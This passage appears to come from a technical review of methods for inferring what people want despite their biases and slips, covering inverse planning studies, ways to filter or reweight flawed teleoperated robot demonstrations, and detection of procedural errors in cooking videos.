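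The 54% has a margin of error of 7 points, so the group may have been evenly split. The researchers had invented the walkers, so nobody could check who was right. Agreement shows that the software makes roughly the same inferences as human onlookers, but Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than that.

Sophisticated planning could easily mislead a household robot. If a man keeps his biscuits on the top shelf behind the flour, a robot might infer that he seldom wants them, or move them within easier reach to help him. A robot that allows for temptation could infer that he finds them too tempting and leave them where they are.

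### False beliefs about how the robot moves

A teleoperator may expect the robot's arm to stop when they release the joystick. The arm may instead drift on and knock over a cup, even though the operator's action would have been right if the arm had stopped as they expected.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, wrote this kind of error into the planner. Their model of a person resembles a Boltzmann chooser, but it calculates the value of each action from what the person expects to happen:

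value of an action = average, over the next states the person expects, of (reward + γ × value of the next state)

Ordinary IRL assumes that the person knows how the machine behaves. Reddy and colleagues instead estimate what the person expects the machine to do, using tasks in which the reward is known, and then use those expectations to infer the reward in a new task. The known tasks need to have different targets, because if the software only sees someone trying to reach a single target, it can explain anything they do by assuming they think every button leads straight there.

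They tested reward inference only in simulation, on a grid of 49 squares. The simulated person had the buttons mixed up in a consistent way, so that pressing "left" might move them down. Ordinary IRL, which assumed that the person knew what the buttons did, failed to learn the reward. Software that first estimated the person's beliefs about the buttons then recovered the reward accurately. A method that tried to learn the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

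The study's human participants were 12 people playing Lunar Lander, whose goal was known. The software compared 100 versions of the game's physics and found that the players' moves would have suited a slower game. For each key press, it then worked out where the player meant the spacecraft to go and chose the action that would come closest in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

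This is good evidence that the estimated beliefs are useful, though nobody knows what the players actually believed. The software used a model trained on earlier players to help each new player, and a model later trained on that player's own games turned out to be the same. People who are new to a set of controls may therefore share a misconception. If so, a robot company could estimate it once for all its operators.

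A company could collect the necessary data by asking operators to put a cup on each of several marks on a table. It would be harder to account for operators' beliefs changing as they practise, because Reddy and colleagues assume fixed beliefs. Their models of continuous movement also had at most seven parameters, and a model of a robot arm touching crockery may need more.

People at home may have false beliefs about a robot even if they never steer it. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum that avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood. The owner doesn't know this and rates the vacuum poorly, and the robot can then wrongly infer how they want the house cleaned.

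Their method, GeReL, infers both the reward and the belief from ratings. It assumes that the owner imagines the best thing the robot could do, given what the owner wants and how they think it moves, and then rates how closely the robot matches this:

rating = highest rating × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the robot would take its i-th action if it behaved as the owner expects. In a simulation by Gong and Zhang, the rater falsely believed that the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. Methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were correct learned nearly the opposite of what the rater wanted. GeReL got the pattern right, with less than half the error of the same method without the adjustment for beliefs.

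Gong and Zhang then showed people videos of a robot fetching coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept the robot dry but made it more likely to spill the coffee. One group saw a wheeled robot and another saw a humanoid, with 12 usable responses from each. The researchers had made the humanoid better at handling the umbrella, but people expected it to be worse. The humanoid group also said they cared more about their robot getting wet, rating their concern 3.67 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.83 in the wheeled-robot group. GeReL inferred the same order of concern from the ratings. Without the adjustment for beliefs, it inferred that people cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry.

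Few studies of biased demonstrators or raters check the inferred preference against what real people said they wanted, so this result is valuable. But it is small and compares two groups without recovering any one person's reward. Gong and Zhang argue that the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their method because they fix the planner in advance. They acknowledge that different combinations of reward and belief can still fit the same ratings, so the answer depends partly on what the method assumes beforehand.

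### Things people fail to notice

Someone carrying tea may reach across a laptop because they never noticed it. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a person who plans with only some of the objects in view. Noticing a useful object leads to a better plan, but each object costs some effort to keep in mind. The model gives every set of objects C a probability:

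P(C) ∝ exp(value of the resulting plan − number of objects in C + bias)

The person acts as if the objects left out of their plan weren't there. Suppose including a laptop improves the plan by 3 but carries a penalty of 1. With no bias, the person includes it with 88% probability. A bias of −4 against noticing laptops lowers that to 12%, although the person cares about the laptop just as much. Failing to notice the laptop differs from noticing it but giving too little weight to one feature of the task, such as how close the cup passes to it.

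Banerjee and colleagues tested the model on simulated drivers in a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. Drivers who crossed ice had a 40% chance of slipping sideways. The software recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones well, but those about parked cars less well, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias. By the same logic, a kitchen robot might learn least about how people attend to the most dangerous objects, such as a lit hob.

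They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave it the true rewards and let it add one bonus for driving on ice and another for ice between cones. It could also adjust how randomly the driver chose and how strongly the driver discounted the future. None of the settings they tried reproduced the behaviour. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the best imitation mostly crossed the first, wandered more, and sometimes missed the destination.

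IRL might have done better with a more flexible reward function, since a separate reward for every move in every position could let it match how often the driver made each move. But those rewards would only describe the driving, and crossing ice would still count as something the driver wanted.

The largest test used ten traffic scenes from real roads, with a simulated driver in one of the cars. About 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to recover three attention biases. Banerjee and colleagues used no human drivers in any of these tests. They also assumed that the software already knew the reward and that drivers chose what to notice once, at the start. A cook's attention keeps moving between the toaster, the pan and the door. A household version would have to track these changes while also inferring what the cook wants. Head-camera video might help, since it gives some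 indication of where people are looking.

### Planning only a little way ahead

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, wrote short-sightedness into the planner and let it vary from moment to moment. Their method, SC-AIRL, trains several policies that share one reward function. Each adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything beyond. A further network then decides how much weight each policy should have in the present situation:

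π(a | s) = sum over depths h of p(h | s) × πₕ(a | s)

Here p(h | s) is the weight on planning h steps ahead in state s. The software learns the reward function by training a network to distinguish people's recorded behaviour from the policies' behaviour, while training the policies to make the two harder to tell apart.

The data came from 52 real people crossing a road on foot and 47 overtaking cars on a highway, all in simulators. The table shows how often the person took the action each method rated most probable, in episodes not used for training.

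| Method | Crossing a road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, with no limit on foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL, with depth varying by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behaviour cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

With a single fixed depth, SC-AIRL achieved more than half of its gain over the standard method for pedestrians, but letting the depth change with the situation mattered more for drivers. Behaviour cloning predicted actions best in both tasks, as expected, since it is trained only to do that. A simple rule using the time left before a collision matched it on the highway, so a high score there doesn't require much insight into the driver.

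Modeling short foresight improved predictions of how people acted but changed the inferred rewards much less. SC-AIRL's rewards had a correlation of about 0.75 with the standard method's for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Rewards from separate training runs of a single method agreed only slightly better, or about as well. Nobody knows these people's true rewards, so both methods could share the same error.

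In one respect, SC-AIRL did separate what pedestrians wanted from what they did. The reward it learned was higher for stepping forward than for standing still in all ten types of road situation examined, although people stood still more often in six of them. Presumably they wanted to cross and were waiting for cars to pass. A robot should likewise be able to recognise that a cook standing beside a kettle wants hot water and does not particularly want to stand there.

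The planning depths in the driving task covered 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Someone who puts a greasy pan aside without soaking it is failing to think about the next morning, which is thousands of time steps away. A household version of the model would need to plan in larger units, such as "soak the pan" and "scrub the pan", and use recordings long enough to include both.

### Plans that fail

A man mixes flour and sugar, opens the fridge and finds no eggs. If the robot assumes that people only pursue goals they can reach, it may conclude that he wanted a bowl of flour and sugar.

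Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model a person as a planner that thinks a few steps ahead, acts on that partial plan, and then thinks again. The planner has a limited search budget, which varies at random each time it plans. It searches for promising next states using a rough estimate of their distance from the goal, and the search is a little random. It can therefore start down a dead end.

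The robot keeps a collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As it sees more actions, it drops guesses that no longer fit and extends the others. This takes much less computation than working out a complete plan for every possible goal in advance.

The main test was a maze with three coloured gems, locked doors, and single-use keys. In one case, a simulated player used a key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, leaving no way through the next door. The software still identified the blue gem as the goal. Over ten such games, six of them inefficient or failed, the correlation between its judgements and those of eight people was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a Boltzmann-type method.

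Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recorded five people playing. After three quarters of each game, the software ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a game of stacking lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Unlike the studies of temptation and foresight, these tests could compare the inferred goal with the player's actual goal.

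*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the planner to cover three kinds of error. A person can pursue a garbled version of their goal, plan too short a distance ahead, or carry out an action they didn't intend. The last two are close to what Reason calls mistakes and slips. In the block game, a player who wanted "pear" might spell "paer". Both human observers and the software recognised "pear" as the goal as soon as the four letters were in place. The Boltzmann method rated "reap" more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

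The more detailed planner helped mainly when the player's planning error changed where they ended up. When a short-sighted plan added only one or two moves in the block game, the Boltzmann method agreed well with people, because treating a small detour as noise does little harm.

Alanqary and colleagues also asked people whether they had seen an error and what it was. People noticed 81% of the errors in the maze and 70% in the block game, but correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time. They still inferred the goals well. Annotators watching chores might therefore give better answers when asked what the person was trying to do than when asked what type of error the person made.

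A kitchen would be much harder for this method than a maze. The software needs a list of possible goals, and none of the test domains had more than 20. It also needs a description of every relevant object and of what each action does. It could infer that the man wanted a cake only if someone had put cakes on the list and specified that making one requires eggs.

### What a household version would need

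Language models can supply some of this knowledge. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to watch a person in a simulated home and suggest several possible goals, with a probability for each. The training required no goal labels. The model received a higher score for goals that made the person's actions probable and seemed plausible in a household, with another language model judging both. It also received a bonus for keeping several goals under consideration.

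The plausibility check keeps the method from favoring goals so broad that almost anything the person does would seem to serve them, such as a goal that includes every object in the kitchen. It also gives a low score to odd goals, such as putting an apple in the dishwasher. In tests with a simulated person, a helper using the full method sped up chores by 19.1%. The speedup was 17.0% without the plausibility check and 10.3% with only one suggested goal at a time. When 12 real people did chores in the simulated home, the full method produced a 19.7% speedup.

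Zhang and colleagues did not write habits or lapses into the model, and a plausibility check may not reveal them. For example, wanting the cups in the left-hand cupboard would pass as a plausible goal for the man in the rented flat. The speed-up measures whether the helper brought the right things, but not whether the person washed their hands before touching them.

Developers would also need tests in which they know both the goal and the bias. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a useful example for false beliefs. It has 134 videos of simulated people looking for things around a home, and 600 questions about what each person wants and believes. In one type of question, someone is about to open a fridge that contains no wine, and the software must infer that, if they are looking for wine, they think the fridge contains some. Jin and colleagues know the right answers because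 they created the simulated people. A similar set of videos could include people who forget a step after an interruption or follow a routine from another kitchen.

None of the planners in these studies has a parameter for forgetting an intended step or for acting from habit, although Banerjee and colleagues' model of attention comes close to representing forgetting. A forgetting parameter could increase after interruptions, as Reason's work suggests it should. A habit parameter could make a familiar routine more likely in a familiar-looking place. Each addition would let the robot explain more errors, but would also give it more ways to mistake something the person wanted for an error.

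The robot doesn't always have to know which bias explains a person's behaviour. If the man leaves the pan on the heat, he may have forgotten it, failed to notice it, planned only as far as breakfast, or believed that the hob turns itself off. In all four cases he wants the heat off, so the robot can turn it off without deciding between them. But he may also be keeping the eggs warm for a second helping. That would fit his behaviour so far too, so the robot might have to wait and see whether he comes back with his plate.

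## How can slips be found in teleoperated demonstrations?

A developer who trains a robot on recorded demonstrations has to decide what to do with any that contain an error. Behaviour cloning would copy the error, and deleting the whole recording would lose everything the person did well, so it helps to find the moment when the error happened. To find slips in teleoperation, researchers mainly look at how a demonstration differs from others of the same task and whether the operator went back to correct something.

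Slips are common when people steer robots. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, a 2026 paper on correcting robot policies by teleoperation, an operator succeeded at a precise insertion task about 40% of the time with the default control setting. With more sensitive controls, the operator reached the target sooner but overshot it and wobbled while lining up.

A minority of bad demonstrations can ruin a policy. For *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, Sojib and Begum (2024) recorded 15 people with no experience of robotics steering robots by tilting a phone. In one task, a real robot had to take a spoon from a holder and drop it into a coffee cup. A policy trained on 100 expert demonstrations succeeded every time. When the researchers replaced 20 of these with recordings in which people struggled (for example, by knocking the holder out of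 place) but still got the spoon into the cup, the new policy never succeeded.

### Comparing demonstrations with one another

Sojib and Begum's BED is a method for finding such recordings. *Good in Bad (GiB)*, by Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), extends BED so that a developer can remove one bad subtask and keep the rest of the demonstration.

Both methods start by giving every demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The software trains a simple policy on the weighted demonstrations and adjusts the weights at the same time, to make this total as small as possible:

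c × (action differences) + h × (end-state differences) + q × (path differences) + k × (expected number of good demonstrations − sum of weights)²

The first term grows when a demonstrator's actions differ from what the policy predicts in similar situations. The second grows when a demonstration ends in an unusual state, such as with the spoon on the table, and the third grows when it takes an unusual path to its final state. Each demonstration's differences count in proportion to its weight, so the software can shrink the total by lowering the weight of any demonstration that doesn't fit. The last term stops the software from setting every weight to zero. The numbers c, h, q and k set how much each term matters.

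The software calculates the usual path and end state as weighted averages, so lowering a demonstration's weight also reduces its influence on what counts as usual. This helps if most demonstrations are good. But if most operators drop the spoon on the table, the table becomes the usual place for it, and the software will give less weight to the demonstrations that put it in the cup. Both methods therefore assume that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. BED also assumes that correct demonstrations resemble one another while errors vary.

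In the spoon task, BED caught 19 of 20 recordings in which novices had failed. Removing what it flagged raised the policy's success from 20% to 100%. BED was much less reliable when an expert deliberately performed the wrong action skillfully. In a simulated task of putting a can in its place, it passed 13 of 30 such demonstrations as correct, because the expert handled the can as efficiently as in the good recordings. These errors were staged, but some of Norman's slips are similar, since a person who puts the sugar bowl lid on a coffee cup may do so very neatly.

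GiB's second stage divides each demonstration into subtasks, such as picking up a coffee pod and putting it in the machine. For each subtask, the software takes the demonstrations with good weights and works out what is normal. It then measures how far every moment of every demonstration is from normal, using the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is a list of numbers that a neural network extracts from the camera images and robot readings to describe the current moment. μ is the average of these lists over the good demonstrations, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each number varies and which ones vary together.

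With a single number, d is the difference from the average in standard deviations. If good operators hold a jug an average of 10 cm above the bowl with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a height of 14 cm has a distance of 4. If the standard deviation is 4 cm, the same height has a distance of 1. With several numbers, d also reflects how unusual their combination is. For example, operators might tilt a jug more steeply as it empties, with a correlation of 0.9. A jug that is one standard deviation steeper and one standard deviation emptier than average then has a distance of about 1. If it is equally steep but one standard deviation fuller than average, the distance is about 4.5, and the jug will probably spill.

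GiB averages the distance over each subtask, ranks all the subtasks and removes the worst. The developer must choose how many to remove. In one simulated task, removing too few left harmful data in the training set, and removing too many left too little data to learn from.

Sojib and colleagues tested GiB on four simulated tasks and on a real robot that had to pick up a piece of broccoli, put it in an open drawer and close the drawer.

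| Training data | Success on the real drawer task | Average success on four simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 15% | 65% |
| Only demonstrations known to be good | 15% | 71% |
| Demonstrations kept by BED | 45% | 71% |
| Subtasks kept by GiB | 70% | 73% |

For the drawer experiment, two of the researchers staged the 20 bad demonstrations by imitating common errors, because they considered it unsafe to have novices make real ones on the robot. The simulated tasks included natural errors by five non-experts, but GiB's lead over BED on those tasks was only two points, within the variation between training runs. So there isn't yet much evidence that filtering by subtask beats filtering by demonstration when the slips are real.

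It is also odd that a policy trained only on the 40 good drawer demonstrations (second row of the table) did no better than one trained on everything. GiB has more data because it keeps good subtasks from bad demonstrations, but BED removes whole demonstrations and still did three times as well as the hand-cleaned set. Chance may partly explain these results, since the first two rows are based on 20 trials each and the others on 40.

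*Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It tested filters that judge each phase of a task separately. On three simulated tasks, these filters were never the best of the three strategies compared, and on two tasks they were the worst.

### When good demonstrations are scarce

An operator who succeeds 40% of the time produces more bad demonstrations than good ones. A developer can throw out complete failures by checking how each recording ends, but that check would miss the operators who knocked the spoon holder aside before succeeding. Comparing operators with each other will also miss any error that most of them make.

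One alternative is to judge each recording by how smoothly the robot moves. In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) acknowledge that BED's assumption that most demonstrations are good may not hold for non-experts. They instead rank demonstrations by spectral power, which is high when the path of the robot's hand has many oscillations and abrupt corrections. Five residents of a retirement facility each steered a robot to open a microwave. Those who gave their ages were between 79 and 86. The researchers trained a separate policy on each person's 15 to 20 demonstrations. Removing the worst-ranked 40% of demonstrations raised the policies' average success rate from 15% to 38%. All five policies improved, though one only went from 10% to 15%.

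This is one of the few tests with people who might teach a robot at home, and the ranking takes seconds to calculate. But a person can fail smoothly, as the researchers acknowledge, and other measures of smoothness have done badly in independent tests. *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success* (Bassi, 2026) examined one that compares the robot's path with a smoothed copy of itself. In a simulated can-moving task, successful demonstrations contained large, decisive movements around the grasp, while in failures the robot tended to hover gently near the can, so the measure ranked the failures higher. A policy trained on the demonstrations selected by this measure succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for a random selection of the same size. A computer program generated these demonstrations, so people's failures may look different.

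Bassi also found that a second measure, which seemed very good at telling skilled operators from unskilled ones, mostly reflected how long they took. It scored 0.952 at separating the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but the length of the recording alone scored 0.957. Filtering demonstrations by this measure would penalise a careful cook for being slow.

Smoothness metrics also miss wrong actions that are performed smoothly. Bedi (2026), in *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, made a simulated arm let go of an object halfway to its destination in 40% of demonstrations. Because the arm always made the same error at the same stage, more data would not average it out. Policies trained on all the demonstrations succeeded 36.0% of the time, compared with 62.7% for those trained on clean data. None of the filters that used only the arm's actions helped. The best filter,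 which also compared the robot's states with those in similar demonstrations, raised the success rate to 48.0%.

Bedi's simulator is simple, but the result implies that a filter for kitchen demonstrations needs data on where objects go, not just on joint movements. A recording of joint movements alone may look normal while an egg rolls off the counter.

### Using the operator's own corrections

If an operator closes the gripper beside a spoon, opens it, moves it two centimetres and tries again, we can guess from that demonstration alone that the first attempt was a slip.

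*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea with a method called ReTVL, which trains a value model to estimate how near the robot is to finishing the task. Such models usually learn from elapsed time, so the 30-second mark of a successful 60-second recording gets a value of 0.5, even if the gripper is closing on empty air. ReTVL learns differently around corrections.

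1. An annotator marks the moment when each retry begins. They don't have to decide when the slip started or when the operator had fully recovered, which would be harder to agree on.
2. Training pushes the model to give the moments around the mark a lower value than those shortly before it and those shortly after it. The estimate should therefore fall as the operator goes wrong and rise as they put things right. Comparisons with moments further from the mark count for less.
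3. Away from the retries, the model learns from the clock as usual.
4. The finished model scores a larger set of demonstrations, in which nobody has to mark the retries. The software cuts each one into short chunks and weights each chunk by how much the value rises during it.

The last step uses this rule:

weight = (rise in value − (μ − 2σ)) / 4σ, limited to between 0 and 1

where μ is the average rise over the dataset and σ is its standard deviation. As an invented example, let μ be 0.02 and σ be 0.05. An average chunk gets a weight of 0.5. If the value falls by 0.10 as the gripper misses the spoon, the formula gives −0.1, so the chunk gets a weight of 0 and the policy doesn't learn from it. If the value then rises by 0.15 during the second attempt, the formula gives 1.15, and the chunk gets the full weight of 1.

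Qin and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm, running each policy 20 times on each of four tasks. They compared ReTVL with plain behaviour cloning and with their own version of the value model behind Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, which learns from progress alone.

| Task | Plain cloning | Progress-based value model | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
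| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

The improvement seems to come from detecting slips. On a separate set of recordings in which people had marked the bad actions, ReTVL gave those actions an average weight of 0.11. The progress-based model gave them 0.54, and plain cloning gives every action full weight. ReTVL's value model needed only 30 annotated demonstrations per task.

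A correction is good evidence of intent because it takes effort, and someone who was happy with the first result would have little reason to make it. Suppose an operator puts a plate down partly off its mat. Someone who wants it on the mat might notice and move it 70% of the time, while someone who doesn't care might move it for some other reason 2% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the operator move the plate, the odds become 35 to 1 that the operator cares about the mat. If the operator leaves the plate where it is, the odds become only about 3 to 1 that the operator doesn't care, because people who care often fail to notice.

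With these invented numbers, a correction is strong evidence about the goal, while the absence of one is fairly weak evidence. The difference should be especially large in teleoperation, where an operator may be unable to feel that a plate has landed badly. ReTVL will also mostly find slips, since people are less likely to notice their own mistakes and lapses.

The inference still assumes that the changes people make usually bring things closer to what they want. This assumption has to come from outside the recordings, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires. It is much weaker than assuming that people usually act well, and it can hold even if every operator misses the spoon on the first try.

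Qin and colleagues mention exploratory retries and failed corrections as exceptions to this. An operator may tug a drawer gently to see if it sticks and then pull harder, in which case the first tug was a sensible test. Or they may nudge a leaning block to straighten it and knock over the stack. ReTVL would wrongly predict that the value falls before the second tug and rises after the nudge.

### What deletion can lose

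A robot will make slips of its own, so it needs examples of how to recover. *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016) describes an early case. The demonstrators failed to grasp objects, bumped the arm into shelves and dropped things, and they tried to correct each error. The researchers kept all of these recordings, including those where the person never finished the task. The robot learned to correct itself, and the researchers thought it would rarely have completed a task without doing so.

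More recent figures support this. In *EgoRecovery* (2026), a robot trained on 50 successful demonstrations and 20 recoveries recovered from 28 of 80 failures. Adding 600 recordings of people recovering from failures raised this to 60 of 80, or to 50 when the recordings were mixed into the training data without any special method.

A filter that looks for unusual behaviour can easily delete such examples. In one coffee-making demonstration, GiB's distance peaked when the operator nudged a coffee pod upright. Few other demonstrations contained a pod in that position, so this was one of the few examples of how to handle it. The distance then fell over the next 200 time steps as the operator recovered. Sojib and colleagues suggest using this pattern to identify recoveries in future, but the current method only ranks each subtask by its average distance. It is also designed for a fixed number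 of subtasks, which it finds from cues such as the gripper opening. When someone retries a grasp, the gripper opens an extra time and the subtasks can be misaligned, so the segmentation is least dependable in recordings that contain corrections.

Deletion can also remove good but unusual ways of doing a task. GiB's developers checked this on a simulated pot with two handles, using 20 demonstrations that used the left handle, 20 that used the right and 20 with errors. BED identified all the bad demonstrations and treated both handles as valid. But the two valid methods were equally common, so the test doesn't show whether BED would keep a rare one. In a family with only one left-handed person, for example, there might be two left-handed demonstrations and 38 right-handed ones. The family member who scrubs the chopping board twice because of a nut allergy would also be in the minority.

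Weighting, as in ReTVL, preserves more of the demonstration than deletion because it can suppress the failed grasp and keep the repair. Another option is to edit the recording. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats each recorded action as the ideal action plus an error and trains the policy towards the ideal one. To do this, it may replace recorded actions with nearby alternatives that make the demonstrations more consistent. This should help with a shaky hand, but it would probably not correct a systematic error, which is already consistent.

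### Learning only part of what a poor demonstration shows

A shaky operator may still carry a cup along a sensible route. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn the route without learning the shaking.

Their method applies to diffusion policies, which generate a movement by starting with random noise and removing it in stages. During training, the software adds noise to recorded movements, and a neural network learns to recover the originals. Heavy noise leaves only the broad shape of a movement visible, so the network learns the overall plan, such as which side of the laptop to pass. With light noise, the plan is already clear, and the network learns fine details, such as how to close the gripper on a handle.

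Ambient Diffusion Policy uses good demonstrations at every noise level and poor ones only at the levels where they help. It uses a shaky demonstration with a sensible route at high noise, which hides the shaking, and a skilful demonstration of the wrong task at low noise, where the network learns technique. The software can find how much noise is enough to hide the shaking by training a classifier to tell good movements from poor ones and raising the noise until the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

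In one simulated experiment, a robot had to sort red and blue blocks into two bins. It had 50 correct demonstrations and 200 in which the colours went into the opposite bins. With the correct demonstrations alone, it put 61.0% of blocks in the right bin, and its failures were mostly due to clumsy handling. Training on both sets in the ordinary way reduced the success rate to 22.7%, because the robot learned to handle blocks well but put them in the wrong bins. Training on the reversed demonstrations only at low noise raised the rate to 93.3%.

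Ordinary mixing can do even more harm in precise work. In *Imperfection for Precision*, Wei, Liu and colleagues at Samsung (2026) trained a robot to plug in a cable. It succeeded on 78.3% of attempts after 100 precise demonstrations, but on only 25.0% when they added 50 less precise ones. They developed a similar method that restricts imperfect data to certain noise levels, which improved success by up to 31.7 percentage points across their tasks.

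These methods don't find slips. In Ambient Diffusion Policy, the user first has to separate good data from poor data, perhaps with a filter like BED, and know what is wrong with the poor data. If an operator puts a cup in the wrong cupboard with perfect technique, the recording is safe to use at low noise but harmful at high noise. The reverse is true for a spill caused by trembling. The experiments used jerky paths from a motion planner, simulated data and recordings from other tasks and robots, so they are still only indirectly relevant to household slips.

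### Finding the moments where a slip matters

A two-centimetre wobble does little harm while an empty gripper crosses the room, but it can be enough to miss a hook. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, measure this difference with a method called SCRIM. They take a trained policy and train a second network, the adversary, to make it fail by adding small disturbances to its movements. A further network estimates the risk of failure after each action. The criticality of a state s is then

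largest value of risk(s, a + δ) − risk(s, a)

where a is the demonstrated action and δ is any disturbance within a fixed limit. In a task with a hammer, criticality was highest just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. Nothing had visibly gone wrong or right at that point, but a small error there would make the hammer fall.

Ciftci and colleagues then trained new policies that gave critical moments more weight. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%. On a real robot, with 25 trials per policy, success rose from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging a roll of tape on a hook. The measure can also flag a lucky success. One demonstrator left a cube balanced on the edge of another, and the recording had a high average criticality even though the stack stayed up.

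A company could use these scores to decide which seconds of a recording an annotator should check for slips. Using them as training weights without that check would be risky, because any slip the operator made at a critical moment would also get extra weight. SCRIM also can't supply recoveries that are missing from the demonstrations.

The adversary also has to learn by trying to cause failures. It needed 50 attempts with the cubes and 150 with the tape, which is acceptable for those objects but less so for a family's glasses. It can only find failures that the designer's test for success would catch. If the test for making breakfast is that the food reaches the table, a disturbance that makes the robot brush raw sausage against the melon would not count as a failure.

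## How can errors be found in video of people doing chores?

Software can find a missed grasp in a teleoperated robot's log, which records every command the operator gives, but video from a head camera has no such log. Although some video datasets include estimates of hand positions, software still has to work out from the images whether someone tipped a jug or only touched it.

Loginova and Keller (2026) note in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* that hands also often partly hide an error, so that it shows up only as a small change in an object. Some errors are barely visible even to a person watching the video, who often can't tell, for example, whether a cook added a third or half a teaspoon of salt.

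Most errors in chores look like ordinary actions, so even a perfect view wouldn't be enough to find them. Software that watches security cameras for fights can rely on fights looking unusual, but pouring water into the wrong bowl looks normal. It is an error only because the recipe says to pour the water into the bowl that contains the oats, in an example from *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror, 2026). A step that seems plausible by itself can also be wrong because it comes too early (*Building Egocentric Procedural AI Assistant*, 2025). Researchers therefore judge each action against a procedure, such as a recipe or an assembly manual, and call the problem procedural error detection.

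### Errors of order and errors of execution

*Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities*, a review of the field by Bacharidis and Argyros (2025), divides errors into two groups. Procedural errors concern which steps people do and when, and include omitting, repeating or adding steps and doing them out of order. Execution errors are correct steps done in the wrong way, for example with poor technique or for too long. In the rented flat, leaving the pan on the heat was a procedural error and spilling the milk was an execution error, but we can't tell from these labels why he did either.

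Software that detects skipped steps can miss badly performed ones, and vice versa. A skipped step can't be seen in any single moment of a video, so the software has to follow the whole task to detect it. A bad pour may be visible within two seconds, but only in fine detail. Feldman and colleagues describe an earlier detector, PREGO, that compares the name of each step with the name of the step it predicted. If someone pours milk at the right time but spills half of it on the counter, PREGO can recognise "pour milk" and report no error.

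Two cooking datasets dominate this research. For *CaptainCook4D*, Peddi, Arya and colleagues (2023) recorded 94.5 hours of video of eight people making 24 recipes in ten real kitchens. The seven categories of error are preparation (such as using a dirty ingredient or the wrong tool), measurement, technique, timing, temperature, missing steps and order. Participants made many of the errors deliberately, some from a script and some improvised, and made others by accident because they weren't experienced cooks. For example, one person making cucumber raita made three planned errors and then forgot to peel the cucumber.

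The other dataset, EgoPER, has 389 videos of people making coffee, tea, oatmeal, quesadillas and pinwheels. Its categories are omission, addition, modification, slip and correction. A modification is a listed step done differently, such as stirring with a knife instead of a spoon. A "slip" is an attempt that fails to achieve the step's goal and needs repair, such as pouring the water into the wrong bowl. EgoPER's label depends on the result, whereas Norman defined slips by what the person intended. Bacharidis and Argyros report that all of EgoPER's errors were scripted, although participants could choose how to act them out. Someone told to skip a step may not hesitate or come back to it later, as someone who forgot it might.

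### How detectors decide that a step is wrong

Many detectors train only on correct performances. They divide each video into steps, learn from several good examples what each step looks like, and flag any moment that doesn't resemble those examples. One detector in Bacharidis and Argyros's review predicts where a person will look next and treats unexpected glances as signs of an error. Developers like training on correct performances because errors are rare and take a lot of work to label. Like the filters for teleoperated demonstrations, these detectors can flag an unusual but good way of doing something. Someone also has to check that the training videos are correct.

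Other detectors compare the video with a task graph. Peddi and colleagues define this as a graph in which each point is a step, an arrow from one step to another means that the first must come before the second, and the arrows never form a loop. For scrambled eggs, "crack the eggs" and "pour the milk" would each have an arrow to "whisk", but no arrow would connect them to each other, so the cook could do them in either order. Whisking before adding the milk would violate the required order. The graph lets the software accept harmless changes of order that a fixed list would count as errors.

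A person can draw the graph, or software can build it from recordings. *Modeling Multiple Normal Action Representations for Error Detection in Procedural Tasks* (2025) built graphs for *CaptainCook4D* from the training videos by counting which steps came before which. A graph built this way lacks any step that every cook in those videos left out, such as washing their hands.

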